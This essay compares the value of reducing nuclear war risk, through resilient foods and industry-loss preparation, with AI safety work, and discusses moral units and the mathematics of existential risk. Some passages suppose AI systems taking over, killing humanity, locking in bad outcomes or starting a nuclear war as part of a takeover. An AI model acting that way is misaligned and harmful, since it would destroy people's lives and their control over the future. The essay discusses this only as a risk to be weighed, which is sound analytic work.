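| Cost of preparation | $26 million to $190 million ($80 million) | $10 million to $100 million ($40 million) |

The two models give nearly the same chance of nuclear war. The survey-based model covers only accidental war, in which one side wrongly believes it is under attack. It takes its starting estimate from an earlier study of false alarms, then lowers it because no such war happened in the 47 years after 1975. Sandberg's estimate is based on the 77 years without a nuclear war since 1945.

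They differ much more on severity. The survey's mean loss from a nuclear war is six times Sandberg's, and its mean loss from a 10% food shock is more than 400 times his. In the survey-based model, about half the benefit of resilient foods comes from the smaller shocks rather than from a full-scale nuclear war between the United States and Russia.

### The AI inputs

Both models use the same estimates for AI, which Denkenberger and colleagues adapted from earlier work by the Oxford Prioritisation Project and others. They estimate the risk over the next 100 years in two ways. One multiplies the total existential risk (2.3% to 38%, with a mean of 16%) by the share that comes from AI (6.4% to 58%, with a mean of 26%), which gives about 4%. The other is a direct estimate of 0.8% to 20%, with a mean of 8%. Giving the 4% two thirds of the weight and the 8% one third produces an expected loss of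 about 5.4% of the future's value.

The value of adding one safety researcher then depends on four more inputs:

- About 500 people (90 to 1,000) will be working on AI safety when dangerous systems arrive.
- Doubling all their work would prevent 3% of the bad outcomes (0.1% to 10%).
- Each person who joins now leads to 2.3 researchers in the eventual community (0.75 to 5).
- A researcher costs $6 million over a career ($3 million to $10 million).

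If 500 extra researchers would prevent 3% of the bad outcomes, each prevents 0.006% on average. The study multiplies this by 1.4, because the first extra researcher achieves more than the last, and by 2.3 for the people who follow. One career, which costs $6 million, then prevents about 0.02% of an expected loss of 5.4% of the future's value, or about a hundred-thousandth of the future's value. The 500 researchers would cost $3 billion, the amount that Denkenberger and colleagues expect AI safety to receive anyway. They compare a dollar spent on resilient foods with a dollar spent on AI safety beyond that $3 billion.

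### What the models found

| Dollar spent on resilient foods | Survey-based model: benefit relative to AI safety | Confidence that foods are better | Sandberg's model: benefit relative to AI safety | Confidence that foods are better |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Next dollar in 2022 | 400 times | 98% | 100 times | 99% |
| Average over the programme | 20 times | 92% | 10 times | 97% |
| 100 millionth dollar | 6 times | 84% | 4 times | 93% |

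In the abstract of the version published in February 2022, the survey-based model's figures are 84% for the last dollar of a $100 million programme and 98% for the next dollar at a time when people had spent less than $1 million on the work. The abstract of a preprint has 86% and 99%, although the results inside the same preprint are 84% and 98%.

The next dollar does so much better because Denkenberger and colleagues assume logarithmic returns, meaning the value of an extra dollar is inversely proportional to the amount already spent. A dollar added to $1 million then does 100 times as much good as one added to $100 million.

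These percentages are not the chance that nuclear war threatens the future more than AI does. To compare the risks themselves, we can multiply the mean yearly chance of war by its mean severity. This gives an expected loss from nuclear war of 0.25% of the future's value per year in the survey-based model and 0.035% in Sandberg's. The loss from AI, spread evenly over a century, is about 0.054% per year. The loss from nuclear war is nearly five times the loss from AI with the survey's inputs, but with Sandberg's, AI's is larger by a factor of about one and a half.

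Resilient foods still do better in Sandberg's model because of their cost and tractability (how much of a problem a given effort can solve). Spending $40 million on them prevents 20% of the loss from a nuclear war. In the AI part of the model, another $3 billion prevents only 3% of the loss, not counting the people whom new researchers attract. Per dollar, resilient foods prevent about 500 times as large a share of the loss they address. This difference affects the result far more than whether a nuclear war destroys 7% or 42% of the future's value.

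### Confidence is not expected value

In *Long-term cost-effectiveness of interventions for loss of electricity/industry*, Denkenberger, Sandberg and colleagues (2021) compared AI safety with preparing for a worldwide loss of electricity. High-altitude nuclear explosions, extreme solar storms or cyberattacks could cause such a loss. The preparation would cost about $30 million to $50 million and consist of backup shortwave radios, plans for moving people, and tested instructions for farming and making tools without industry.

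One model used a poll of people at a 2018 effective altruism conference. Their answers implied that a global loss of industry would destroy 16% of humanity's potential and that preparation would prevent 40% of the damage. The other model used Sandberg's figures, which were 7% and 3%, respectively. Both models gave at least 99% confidence that the next dollar would do more good if spent on this preparation than on AI safety. For the last dollar, confidence was 88% in the poll-based model and 50% in Sandberg's.

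In Sandberg's model, the last dollar spent on preparation had a 50% chance of doing more good than a dollar spent on AI safety, but did only a twentieth as much good in expectation. Across the whole programme, the average dollar had a 76% chance of doing more good, but did only a fifth as much in expectation. The expected value of AI safety work is higher because it has a small chance of doing an enormous amount of good. Similarly, a guaranteed $1 beats a 10% chance of $100 nine times out of ten, but is worth only a tenth as much on average.

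Denkenberger and colleagues think the percentages are more reliable than the averages, because a few extreme values can change an average greatly. That is true, but maximising expected value requires using the averages. In the food study, both measures favour resilient foods.

### Who supplied the numbers

The researchers sent the survey behind the 42% to 32 people, and only eight replied. Two of the eight had co-written the paper and four were affiliated with ALLFED, Denkenberger's food-resilience organisation (the two groups may overlap). Denkenberger and colleagues acknowledge that people at ALLFED may overestimate both the damage from a nuclear war and the benefits of preparing for it. The survey also asked how much a war would reduce humanity's potential, which assumes that the effect is negative.

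Three of the paper's four authors had ties to ALLFED, which could gain funding if donors accepted their conclusion. Janzwood (2023), in *Evaluation 3*, considered the paper's disclosure of this conflict of interest sufficient and thought such conflicts were common and hard to avoid, because the people who know a subject well often work on it. Janzwood also disclosed being a friend and former colleague of Sandberg.

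Janzwood was one of three reviewers who evaluated the paper for The Unjournal, which publishes open reviews of research. Their overall ratings were 40, 80 and 65 out of 100 (Taylor 2023, *Evaluation Summary and Metrics*). Bates (2023), a specialist in cost-effectiveness analysis, gave the 40 and wrote the most detailed criticism, in *Evaluation 1*.

Bates found it absurd on its face that about $86 million could prevent around 40% of the harm from a full-scale nuclear war. The estimate seemed to leave out the cost of spreading the knowledge and supplying raw materials, and to assume that distribution networks would survive the war. In *Authors' response to Unjournal evaluations*, Denkenberger, Sandberg and colleagues (2023) agreed that their cost estimate was probably too low and said they had raised it. If the true cost is ten times higher, the first dollars spent on the programme could keep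 most of their advantage over AI safety, but the last dollars lose it.

Bates also objected that the paper compares resilient foods only with AI safety and never with doing nothing, so a weak case for resilient foods could look strong beside an even weaker one for AI safety. Bates added that companies might develop the foods without donations, since anyone who could sell cheap food in a famine would make large profits.

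In reply, Denkenberger and colleagues found resilient foods to be about 10,000 times as cost-effective as Coefficient Giving's least cost-effective grants. Their median estimate implies that spending $100 million on resilient foods would add about 2% to the value of humanity's future. Such a large return is a reason to doubt the inputs, especially since so few people supplied them.

Bates also objected that Sandberg's model was really a survey of one person, who was an author, so its agreement with the survey-based model was weak support. The authors replied that Sandberg had not seen the survey-based inputs, but accepted that researchers in such a small field may influence each other.

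The paper claims that its result is robust because reversing it would take three unfavourable inputs at once in the survey-based model and five in Sandberg's. But the authors tested only values within the ranges they had chosen. Bates pointed out that the result could also reverse if the true value of a single input lay outside its range.

Hanea (2023), in *Evaluation 2*, asked whether anything might affect both risks, since the models treat them as independent. The modellers replied that many things would, such as the use of AI in nuclear command and the loss of chip factories in a war. They left these links out because modelling them properly would have taken a much longer paper.

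Bates concluded that it would be premature to move money from AI safety to resilient foods because of this paper alone. The authors said they had never meant to argue for that, and that they had chosen AI safety as a benchmark because many people consider AI the greatest existential risk.

### Grilo's estimate

Vasco Grilo, who disagreed with Shulman about the indirect effects of nuclear war, reached nearly the opposite conclusion. His estimate of about 6 in a trillion per year for extinction from nuclear war, or more exactly 5.93 × 10⁻¹², comes partly from multiplying three numbers:

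1. The chance per year that someone uses a nuclear weapon in war is 1.31%.
2. If that happens, the chance that the world cannot produce enough food for everyone is 4.22%.
3. If food production falls that far, the chance of extinction is 1 in a million.

The product is 5.53 × 10⁻¹⁰. Grilo also estimated 6.36 × 10⁻¹⁴ from the death tolls of past wars. The final figure is the geometric mean of the two estimates (the square root of their product).

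Grilo guessed that the extinction risk from AI is 0.001% per year, or 1.69 million times the nuclear risk. He also estimated that the world spends 35.4 times as much on reducing nuclear risk ($4.04 billion a year) as on reducing AI risk ($114 million). Multiplying the two ratios implies that AI poses 59.8 million times as much extinction risk per dollar of current spending as nuclear war. He expects the ratio between the cost-effectiveness of the best AI grants and that of the best nuclear grants to be far smaller, partly because work on nuclear war has indirect benefits.

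Readers objected most to how low the nuclear estimate was. The chance of 1 in a million comes from the typical mammal species' lifespan of about a million years. One reader pointed out that this is an average over all conditions, while the calculation should use the risk during a worldwide famine. Grilo replied that humans are normally much safer than other mammals, so only a famine would make them as vulnerable as a typical species. His reply is a guess about human resilience, and the lifespans of other mammals provide little evidence for it.

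Another reader argued that an estimate has to include the chance that the model is wrong. If there is a 10% chance that the true risk is above 0.001%, the best estimate must be at least 0.0001%, even if the risk is zero in the other 90% of cases. Before the 2008 financial crisis, for example, some models implied that mass defaults on mortgage investments were almost impossible. Grilo answered that his model would have to miss 99.9998% of the risk for the superforecasters' estimate to be right. But when a model's result is this close to zero, nearly all of the estimated risk may well come from the chance that the model is wrong.

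He also lowers the result by combining the two estimates with a geometric mean. If either estimate could be right, an expected value calculation should use their ordinary average, which is about 47 times as large. The spending figures are uncertain too. The nuclear figure comes from 80,000 Hours' rough guess of $1 billion to $10 billion, most of it government money that may not fund the projects a donor would choose.

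### Why the answers differ

The two estimates differ mainly in how they treat a nuclear war's effect on the future. Grilo's ratio counts only near-term extinction, while the food study counts every lasting loss, including failure to recover and worse values. Both use similar chances of war. Grilo's figure for AI is about 50 times lower than the food study's, which makes the risk from AI look smaller relative to nuclear war than it otherwise would in his ratio.

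The next table keeps Grilo's spending figures and changes only the risks. The superforecasters' nuclear figure is their yearly estimate up to 2050.

| Source of the nuclear estimate | Yearly loss from nuclear war | Yearly loss from AI | AI risk per dollar spent, relative to nuclear |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grilo, extinction only | 0.0000000006% | 0.001% | 59.8 million |
| Superforecasters, extinction only | 0.00036% | 0.001% | about 100 |
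| Sandberg, all lasting losses | 0.035% | 0.054% | about 55 |
| Survey, all lasting losses | 0.25% | 0.054% | about 8 |

Spending on AI risk still ranks above spending on nuclear risk in every row, because the world spends so much less on AI risk. The food study favours resilient foods because it considers a single measure against the effects of nuclear war, one that had received almost no funding, rather than the average dollar spent on nuclear risk.

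How much spending on resilient foods is justified still depends on how severe a nuclear war would be. In Sandberg's model, almost all of the benefit of resilient foods comes from full-scale nuclear war, so it rises and falls with the *L* of such a war. All else equal, the 100 millionth dollar spent on resilient foods is more cost-effective than AI safety only if *L* is above about 1.75%, while the next dollar is more cost-effective if *L* is above about 0.07%. Ord's estimates imply an *L* of about 2% for a full-scale war, which is just enough to justify the whole programme. The losses that Arepo's calculators give for a collapse would also be enough if most full-scale wars caused a collapse.

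### AI inputs that are out of date

The paper cites GPT-3, a language model from 2020, as evidence that AI was becoming more general, and several of its AI inputs are just as dated. It puts spending on AI safety at about $10 million a year, based on a 2017 article. Grilo's count for 2023 is more than 11 times as high. The authors defended their total of $3 billion by saying that donors had already pledged over $1 billion, but one of their sources is a news story about Microsoft's $1 billion investment in OpenAI, which was not a donation to safety research.

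The timescale is a bigger problem. Denkenberger and colleagues spread AI risk over 100 years and count the cost of a researcher's whole career. If AI systems surpass people within a decade, most of that career will come too late to help. The number of human researchers is also a poor measure of safety work if AI systems do much of it. The expected loss of 5.4% over a century is lower than Ord's 10% risk of an AI existential catastrophe, so the model may underestimate the danger from AI.

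Faster AI progress would also reduce the value of resilient foods. According to the paper, advanced AI would either destroy humanity or provide much better ways to survive a famine, so the preparation would be of little use after that. If it stayed useful for 10 years instead of the 75 in Sandberg's model, the 100 millionth dollar spent on it would go from 4 times as good as spending on AI safety to about half as good, and the next dollar would go from 100 times as good to about 13 times. The next dollar is also worth less than it was in 2022, because ALLFED had received $2.88 million from a single funder by the end of 2023.

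## Should the unit be lives lost or expected future value?

Under Ord's estimates, the gap between AI and nuclear war depends heavily on the unit. If a nuclear war kills 5 billion people and an AI takeover kills half of humanity, the expected deaths from AI this century are 1.6 times those from nuclear war. But his estimate of the chance of an existential catastrophe is 100 times as high for AI. With the tournament superforecasters' figures, the unit can even change which risk ranks higher, since nuclear war mostly comes out worse by deaths and AI by the chance of extinction.

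### The case for future value

A person who starves in 2300 suffers as much as one who starves today. Wilkinson's *How to neglect the long term* lists Henry Sidgwick, Frank Ramsey and Parfit among those who have argued that the date of a benefit or harm makes no moral difference. On the total view, it is also a loss if people who would have had good lives never exist. The comparison then depends almost entirely on how many people could live in the future. Bostrom's cautious estimate is 10¹⁶ future lives, which assumes that a billion people live on Earth at a time for another billion years. By that estimate, extinction would lose about two million times as many lives as a war that killed 5 billion people and was followed by a full recovery.

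Future value also includes harms that a death count leaves out, such as a permanent dictatorship that takes power peacefully. This is a strong reason to prefer future value as the unit for AI.

Its effect on the comparison is to make nuclear deaths almost irrelevant in themselves. A nuclear war then matters mainly through its *L*.

### The case for lives

People who hold a person-affecting view reply that someone who never exists is not deprived of anything. If only people alive today count, an AI takeover that kills all 8 billion of them is 1.6 times, rather than two million times, as bad as a nuclear war that kills 5 billion.

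These views have less clear implications for later generations. A nuclear war or an AI takeover would change who meets whom and when they have children, so after a few generations almost everyone alive would be someone who would not otherwise have existed. On a strict person-affecting view, none of these people are victims, because none of them would have had a better life without the catastrophe. A wider version compares how well off future people would be, whoever they are. Lasting poverty after a collapse and lasting oppression under a dictator then count as losses, but the absence of people after extinction does not. Both a collapse and a dictatorship could therefore be worse than a painless extinction.

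Shulman and Thornley also argue that voters would soon remove a government that treated the non-existence of future generations as an overwhelming loss, because it would have to demand great sacrifices for tiny reductions in risk. It might build colonies cut off from the rest of the world, pay scientists to stay out of slightly dangerous fields, and cut pensions and medical care to cover the cost. A policy that values citizens' lives according to the value they already place on their own safety could last.

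Such a policy would give nuclear war more weight. Shulman and Thornley expect that a government focused on the far future would move some money from nuclear risk to AI and pandemics. They think this shift would make little difference to existential risk, because the best work on AI is already worth funding for the lives it saves now. Citizens could also pay something for the far future. If each American gave $5 a year, the $1.65 billion raised would be enough to fund large refuges from which survivors could rebuild.

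This is a good argument about what governments can do with taxpayers' money. It doesn't show that deaths are the right measure of how bad a catastrophe is, and it doesn't apply to private donors.

Lives also seem easier to estimate. The possible death tolls of a full-scale nuclear war differ by a factor of about fourteen, while published figures for the number of future people run from about 30 billion to 10⁵⁸. *Axiological Cluelessness* (Kruus, 2025) collects evidence that long-range forecasts are poor. Philip Tetlock studied political and economic experts for twenty years and found that the accuracy of their forecasts fell towards chance about five years ahead. Some demographers think nobody should forecast population more than about 30 years ahead.

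The evidence on deaths is much better for nuclear war than for AI, where both the probability and the death toll are largely guesses. Someone who trusts only firm evidence will therefore favour work on nuclear war, regardless of which danger is greater. Leaving out the far future because it is uncertain also amounts to valuing it at zero, which is no better supported than the other estimates.

### A high risk makes the future short

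Thorstad's objections to huge estimates of future value accept the total view and expected value, and then dispute the arithmetic. The simplest model in *High risk, low reward* assumes that every century is worth the same amount, *v*, and has the same risk of extinction, *r*. The expected value of the future is then:

**Value of the future = *v* × (1 − *r*) ÷ *r***

If the risk is *r* per century, the expected number of further centuries is (1 − *r*) ÷ *r*, or roughly 1/*r* when *r* is small. That is 999 centuries at a risk of 0.1% but only 4 at 20%.

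Suppose the risk is the same every century, and a policy cuts this century's risk by a fraction *f* without affecting later centuries. The policy is worth *f* × *v*, where *v* is the value of one century, regardless of the initial risk. Cutting the risk by a tenth is worth a tenth of a century, whether the risk falls from 20% to 18% or from 2% to 1.8%. A higher risk leaves more to cut, but it also shortens the future that the policy protects, and the two effects cancel. If the policy instead cuts the risk by one percentage point, it is worth half a century when the risk is 2% but only a twentieth of a century when the risk is 20%. People who warn that the risk is very high and will stay high therefore weaken their own case that the stakes are astronomical.

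The result is less sensitive to other assumptions than one might expect. At a 20% risk per century, a policy that cut the risk by a tenth in every future century would still be worth only 5/9 of a century's value. Assuming that the value of each century grows makes a bigger difference. If it rises with the square of the century's number, counting from the present one, cutting this century's risk by a tenth is worth about 50,000 times the value of the present century at a risk of 0.2%, but only 4.5 times at 20%.

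These values are modest only when compared with figures like 10¹⁶. If a century contains 10 billion lives, a tenth of a century contains a billion, and any policy that achieved a gain of that size would be among the best in history.

Nuclear deaths carry much more weight if the expected future is short. If the risk of extinction is 20% per century and each century would hold 10 billion lives, the expected future holds 40 billion lives. A nuclear war that kills 5 billion people and is followed by full recovery is then about a tenth as bad as extinction, which would kill the 8 billion people alive today and prevent the 40 billion future lives.

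It can also narrow the gap between extinction and collapse. Suppose recovery takes 500 years, those years have no value, and the 20% risk continues throughout. The survivors have a 33% chance of lasting that long, so *L* is 0.67. But if the risk comes entirely from advanced technology, which the survivors would lack, they could still expect four more centuries after recovering, and *L* would be close to zero.

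### Three ways to overestimate the stakes

Bostrom argued that reducing existential risk by a millionth of a percentage point is worth at least 100 million lives, since 10⁻⁸ × 10¹⁶ lives = 10⁸ lives. Thorstad (2023), in *Three mistakes in the moral mathematics of existential risk*, objects that this is a reduction in cumulative risk, the chance of humanity dying out at any time in the next billion years. For humanity to have even a 1 in 100 million chance of lasting that long, the risk must average below about 2 in a million per century for ten million centuries. People today can affect the risk in their own century and perhaps a few more, but they cannot make thousands of later generations equally careful.

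The second mistake is to ignore background risk, meaning all the other dangers that could destroy what a policy saves. Piers Millett and Andrew Snyder-Beattie considered a $250 billion programme that would cut the risk of biological catastrophe by 1%. In one of their models, it costs $18 to $50 per year of life saved, assuming humanity otherwise survives for a million years. Thorstad recalculated this with a total existential risk of 20% per century and got $7,100 to $20,000. If the programme reduces the risk only in this century, the cost rises to $35,000 to $100,000. The best global health charities save a year of life for about $100.

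Background risk reduces the long-run value of work on both nuclear war and AI, so by itself it doesn't change their ranking. But a high risk from AI greatly reduces the future value saved by preventing nuclear extinction, because that future could still be lost to AI. The risk of nuclear extinction is small, so it only slightly reduces the value of work on AI. The lives that nuclear work saves in the meantime still count in full.

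The third mistake is to assume that humanity will fill all the space available to it. If birth rates stay low, there may be fewer than 30 billion future people. Thorstad suggests that the long-run effect of a large war or famine could then be within a factor of 10 to 100 of the effect of extinction. This narrows the gap between the two catastrophes considerably.

Slower settlement of space has a similar effect even in optimistic models. In Christian Tarsney's model, humanity spreads outward at a tenth of the speed of light, and spending to prevent extinction does more good than spending on global health if the extinction risk is below about 1.3% per century. If settlers instead spend a thousand years filling each new planet before moving on, as Thorstad assumes, the risk has to be below about 0.15% per century.

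Conscious AI systems could change this, as Thorstad acknowledges, because people could program them to want to expand. A vast population is more plausible if most of it is digital. A mostly digital population would make AI more important relative to nuclear war, because the value of the future would depend mainly on whether conscious AI systems existed and had good lives.

### Could the time of perils end?

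The future can be enormously valuable despite high risk now if the danger is temporary. *High risk, low reward* calculates the value of cutting this century's risk by a tenth if the risk is 20% per century during a time of perils and much lower afterwards. The values below are measured in centuries like the present one.

| Risk per century afterwards | Perils last 2 centuries | 5 centuries | 10 centuries | 20 centuries |
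|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1.6 | 0.9 | 0.4 | 0.1 |
| 0.1% | 16 | 8.3 | 2.8 | 0.4 |
| 0.01% | 160 | 82 | 26.9 | 3.0 |

The perils have to be short as well as temporary. Someone who faces a 20% chance of death on each day of a single weekend should do a great deal to survive it, but if they faced the same chance every day for a year, they would almost certainly die and might do better to enjoy the time left.

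Thorstad doubts the usual reasons for expecting safety soon. One reason is that richer societies will spend more on protecting themselves. But the economic model behind this argument, by Leopold Aschenbrenner, treats consumption as the source of danger, whereas most people who worry about extinction worry about new technology. Another reason is that humanity will settle other planets. Thorstad replies that a few colonists on Mars would be unlikely to stop an AI able to take over the Earth.

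A self-sufficient space colony would protect much better against nuclear war than against AI, since soot and fallout would stay on Earth. If humanity relies on space settlement to avoid extinction, the risk of extinction from nuclear war could end long before the risk from AI.

*High risk, low reward* leaves aside the possibility that AI itself ends the time of perils. Bernard (2023) examines it in *Charting the precipice*, a report for the research organisation Rethink Priorities. If people build very capable AI that reliably shares their aims, it might stop dangerous AI systems, detect engineered diseases early and help people settle space. The risk could then stay very low for a very long time.

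Bernard breaks the argument into 18 premises. Some seem fairly safe to assume, for example that companies will have strong incentives to use advanced AI. Others are harder to accept. The AI would have to keep its aims indefinitely, stay out of the hands of anyone who would misuse it, and prevent wars between great powers. It might also need a level of surveillance that people would refuse.

If all 18 premises were necessary and independent, and each had a 50% chance of being true, the chance that they were all true would be 0.00038%. At 75% each it would be 0.56%, and at 90% it would be 15%. Bernard offers the first two figures only as illustrations. They are probably too pessimistic, because the premises are not independent and some are unnecessary. For example, an AI able to prevent engineered pandemics would probably also be good at stopping hostile AI, and the future could be immensely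 valuable without digital minds.

If the argument is right, AI becomes more important relative to nuclear war, because avoiding an AI catastrophe would help end the other dangers, while the danger from AI would remain after a nuclear war was avoided. The main long-run reason to prevent a nuclear war before advanced AI arrives would be the war's effect on who builds the AI and how carefully they build it.

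*Contra Thorstad on the Mathematics of Existential Risks* gives another reply, which holds even if the risk never falls. Advanced technology might create an immense amount of wellbeing in a short time, before humanity died out. A nuclear collapse would then be nearly as bad as extinction if the survivors were unlikely to reach that technology.

### Small chances of a vast future

Chappell (2025), in *Rule High Stakes In, Not Out*, argues that Thorstad's doubts matter less than they seem to, because a 1% chance of a vast future is enough to make the expected stakes vast. If there is a 99% chance that the future holds 40 billion lives and a 1% chance that it holds 10¹⁶, the expected number is about 10¹⁴, or 2,500 times the lower figure. Showing that the future will probably be short therefore does little to lower the expected number.

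One reader objected that anyone who gives a vast future a real chance must be absurdly confident that extinction risk will be tiny in the distant future, but withdrew the objection after working out that the risk only has to fall roughly in inverse proportion to the number of centuries survived. Suppose it is 1 in 5 this century, 1 in 6 in the next, 1 in 7 in the one after, and so on. The expected number of centuries survived then grows without limit, but so slowly that it reaches only about 58 over a billion years. This pattern therefore gives a vast expected value only if later centuries are worth much more than ours. If the second century is worth twice as much as this one, the third three times as much, and so on, the expected total over a billion years is about 40 million times the value of this century.

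Thorstad answered Chappell in a blog post, Reflective Altruism's *Epistemics (Part 10)* (2025). The time of perils hypothesis combines several strong claims: that the risk is 10% to 20% this century, that it will soon fall by a factor of 10,000 or more, and that it will stay low for perhaps a billion years. Thorstad sees no reason to give the combination a starting probability of 1%. Anyone can invent a future with enormous stakes, such as one in which a dictator tortures everyone for ages. Most of these futures must have a tiny probability because they exclude each other. Chappell replied in a comment that there is no special reason to treat Thorstad's own starting assumptions as the default.

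Chappell is right that a low probability can be enough, but Thorstad is right that the probability needs evidence, and that an argument that relies on a small chance at every step ends up with a tiny chance overall. The case for a time of perils is better than the case for Carol because it describes ways the risk could fall.

Some thinkers would ignore very small probabilities. The mathematician Émile Borel suggested a threshold of 1 in a million, and the philosopher Bradley Monton suggested 5 in 10¹⁶. Greaves and MacAskill, whom Thorstad quotes, reply that people sensibly wear seat belts on a 500-mile drive, which has about a 1 in a million risk of death. They think $1 billion of well-chosen spending would have at least a 1 in 100,000 chance of preventing an existential catastrophe from AI.

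A probability threshold excludes future value sooner for nuclear war than for AI. Suppose a policy lowers the chance of a full-scale nuclear war by 0.1 percentage points, and such a war would have a 1 in 50 chance of destroying the future. The policy then has a 1 in 50,000 chance of saving the future. If there is only a 1% chance that the future would be vast, the policy's chance of saving a vast future is 1 in 5 million, which is below Borel's threshold. A policy that lowers the chance of an AI existential catastrophe by the same 0.1 percentage points has a 1 in 100,000 chance of saving a vast future, which is above the threshold. Someone who used this threshold would count both lives and future value for the AI policy, but only lives for the nuclear one.

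### What if the future is bad?

*L* requires the expected future to be better than extinction, and Kruus doubts that anyone can know whether it is. Farmed and wild animals may experience more suffering than pleasure, conscious AI systems might live as slaves, and nobody can forecast how people will behave in a million years. If a good future and an equally bad one are equally likely, the expected value of the future is zero. Preventing extinction is then worth only the lives of people alive now or in the near future.

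If the future is large, a slightly better than even chance that it will be good is enough to change this. Kruus calculates that with 10¹⁸ future lives, a 50.01% chance that the future is good overall gives it an expected value equal to 10¹⁴ good lives. With only 10¹⁴ future lives, the future would have to be certain to be good to have the same expected value. Doubt about whether the future will be good therefore weakens the case for future value most when the future is small.

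One reason to think the future is more likely to be good than bad is that most people want good lives for themselves and their children, and very few want misery for its own sake. Chappell similarly argues that things that seem good by common sense, such as good government and the absence of nuclear war, are more likely to help the far future than to harm it. Anthony DiGiovanni replied in a comment on Chappell's essay that this argument fails if people's probabilities are imprecise. If someone can only put the probability of a good future somewhere between 40% and 60%, a slight reason for optimism isn't enough to show that a good future is more likely than a bad one.

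This uncertainty lowers the long-run value of preventing extinction from any cause, but it does not make every AI catastrophe less important. Greaves and MacAskill, in a passage Kruus quotes, point out that a long-lasting civilisation would exist with or without a bad AI lock-in, so improving it is worthwhile even if its expected value is negative. Suppose the future is equally likely to be worth 100 or −100, which gives an expected value of zero. Extinction would leave the expected value at zero, but a lock-in that lowered the chance of the good future from 50% to 40% would reduce it to −20.

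Someone who is very unsure whether the future will be good should therefore still care about AI lock-in. They should judge nuclear war mainly by how many people it would kill and how it would affect the survivors' values and institutions. An AI takeover that killed everyone would be harder to judge, because any civilisation the AI systems built could also be good or bad.

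## How should the benefits of one intervention against both risks be added?

Suppose every nuclear-armed country signs a treaty that keeps AI systems out of nuclear command. The treaty lowers the chance of a nuclear war this century by 0.1 percentage points and the chance of an AI catastrophe by 0.01 points. These figures and the others in the table are invented.

| | Nuclear war | AI catastrophe | Total |
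|---|---|---|---|
| Fall in probability (percentage points) | 0.1 | 0.01 | – |
| Expected deaths if it happens | 2 billion | 4 billion | – |
| Expected lives saved | 2 million | 0.4 million | 2.4 million |
| *L* if it happens | 0.05 | 0.9 | – |
| Future value saved | 0.005% | 0.009% | 0.014% |

Preventing nuclear war accounts for 83% of the lives the treaty saves but only 36% of the future value it preserves. The treaty lowers the chance of a nuclear war by ten times as much as it lowers the chance of an AI catastrophe. An AI catastrophe would kill twice as many people, so the treaty still saves more lives by preventing nuclear war. But *L* is 18 times as high for an AI catastrophe, so the treaty preserves more future value by preventing that.

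### The break-even point

The two long-run benefits are equal when the fall in nuclear risk times the *L* of a nuclear war equals the fall in AI risk times the *L* of an AI catastrophe. Rearranging gives:

**Break-even *L* of nuclear war = *L* of AI catastrophe × (fall in AI risk ÷ fall in nuclear risk)**

The treaty's break-even point is 0.9 × (0.01 ÷ 0.1) = 0.09. Reducing the risk of nuclear war provides more of the long-run benefit if nuclear war's *L* is above 0.09, and reducing AI risk provides more if it is below. Only the ratio of the two reductions matters, so a treaty half as effective against both risks would have the same break-even point.

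The same calculation works for deaths. Reducing the risk of nuclear war accounts for more of the lives saved if such a war would kill more than 400 million people on average. If there were almost no cooling and only the explosions killed people, the toll would be about 360 million, so reducing the AI risk would provide the larger benefit in both lives and future value.

Published values of *L* for a full-scale nuclear war range from about 0.02, which Ord's estimates imply, to a mean of 0.42 in the resilient foods survey. The next table uses both values and varies *L* for an AI catastrophe.

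| *L* of nuclear war | *L* of AI catastrophe | Saved by preventing nuclear war | Saved by preventing AI catastrophe | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.02 | 0.9 | 0.002% | 0.009% | 0.011% |
| 0.05 | 0.9 | 0.005% | 0.009% | 0.014% |
| 0.42 | 0.9 | 0.042% | 0.009% | 0.051% |
| 0.05 | 0.3 | 0.005% | 0.003% | 0.008% |
| 0.05 | 1.5 | 0.005% | 0.015% | 0.020% |

Raising *L* for nuclear war from its lowest to its highest value makes the treaty almost five times as valuable and reduces AI's share of the benefit from 82% to 18%. If *L* were −0.08, as in the earlier example of a rebuilt civilisation with better prospects than ours, preventing the war would reduce the future's value by 0.008% and cancel nearly all the gain from reducing AI risk.

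### Benefits that overlap

Interventions can make each other less useful. Shulman and Thornley imagine an engineered disease with a 10% chance of infecting more than 1,000 people and, if it does, a 10% chance of causing an existential catastrophe, for a total risk of 1%. Safer research would halve the first chance, and a system for detecting new diseases would halve the second. Either measure alone lowers the total risk by 0.5 percentage points, but once one is in place, adding the other lowers it by only 0.25 points. The treaty's figures should therefore include only its effects beyond what countries will do anyway. If better warning systems had already halved the nuclear risk it addresses, its nuclear benefit would fall to 1 million lives and 0.0025% of the future.

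Very large projects cause a different problem. In *Averting Catastrophes*, Martin and Pindyck (2015) imagine two catastrophes that will certainly happen unless people pay to avert them, each of which would halve consumption. People would give up 40% of their consumption to avert one, but only 60% to avert both, because a second sacrifice hurts more when they are poorer. If averting each one cost 35%, they would do best to avert one and accept the other. This doesn't matter for a cheap treaty, but it would for a government that planned to spend a large share of national income on safety.

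A nuclear war might also make an AI catastrophe more likely, and that harm is easy to count twice. If a war would raise the chance of an AI takeover by 2 percentage points, lowering the chance of war by 0.1 points also lowers the chance of a takeover by 0.002 points. The *L* of nuclear war should already include this effect. If the 0.01-point reduction for AI also includes it, the sum counts a fifth of the AI benefit twice. A war that an AI system starts as part of a takeover should also be counted under only one of the two risks.

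### Mixed units

The benefits against both risks should be counted in the same unit, even though nuclear war looks worst in lives and AI looks worst in future value. With Bostrom's 10¹⁶ future lives, the AI benefit of 0.009% of the future is 900 billion lives and the nuclear benefit of 0.005% is 500 billion, so the AI benefit is 1.8 times as large. Comparing the 900 billion with only the 2 million lives saved from nuclear war would make the AI benefit seem 450,000 times as large, because it leaves out the future value that preventing nuclear war also saves.

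Shulman and Thornley warn against the related mistake of counting future lives to work out cost-effectiveness and then applying a threshold that governments use for present ones. The treaty would save 0.014% of 10¹⁶ lives, or 1.4 trillion. At $10 million each, the value of a statistical life used earlier, it would be worth $14 quintillion, which is more than 100,000 times the world's annual output, and nobody has agreed to pay that much for lives in the distant future.

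Adding today's deaths to future value is also an error, because *L* covers all value from now on and so already includes them. With 10¹⁶ future lives, counting the 2.4 million again makes almost no difference. But if 8 billion people are alive and only 40 billion more will ever live, a war that kills 2 billion people and has no later effects has an *L* of 2 ÷ 48, or about 0.04. Today's deaths would then make up most of the assumed *L* of 0.05, so adding the 2 million lives to the 0.005% would count most of the loss twice.

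Anyone reporting both lives saved and future value saved can leave people alive today out of the second figure so that they aren't counted twice. People who think present lives deserve extra weight should choose that weight openly instead of getting it by double counting.

### Misleading averages

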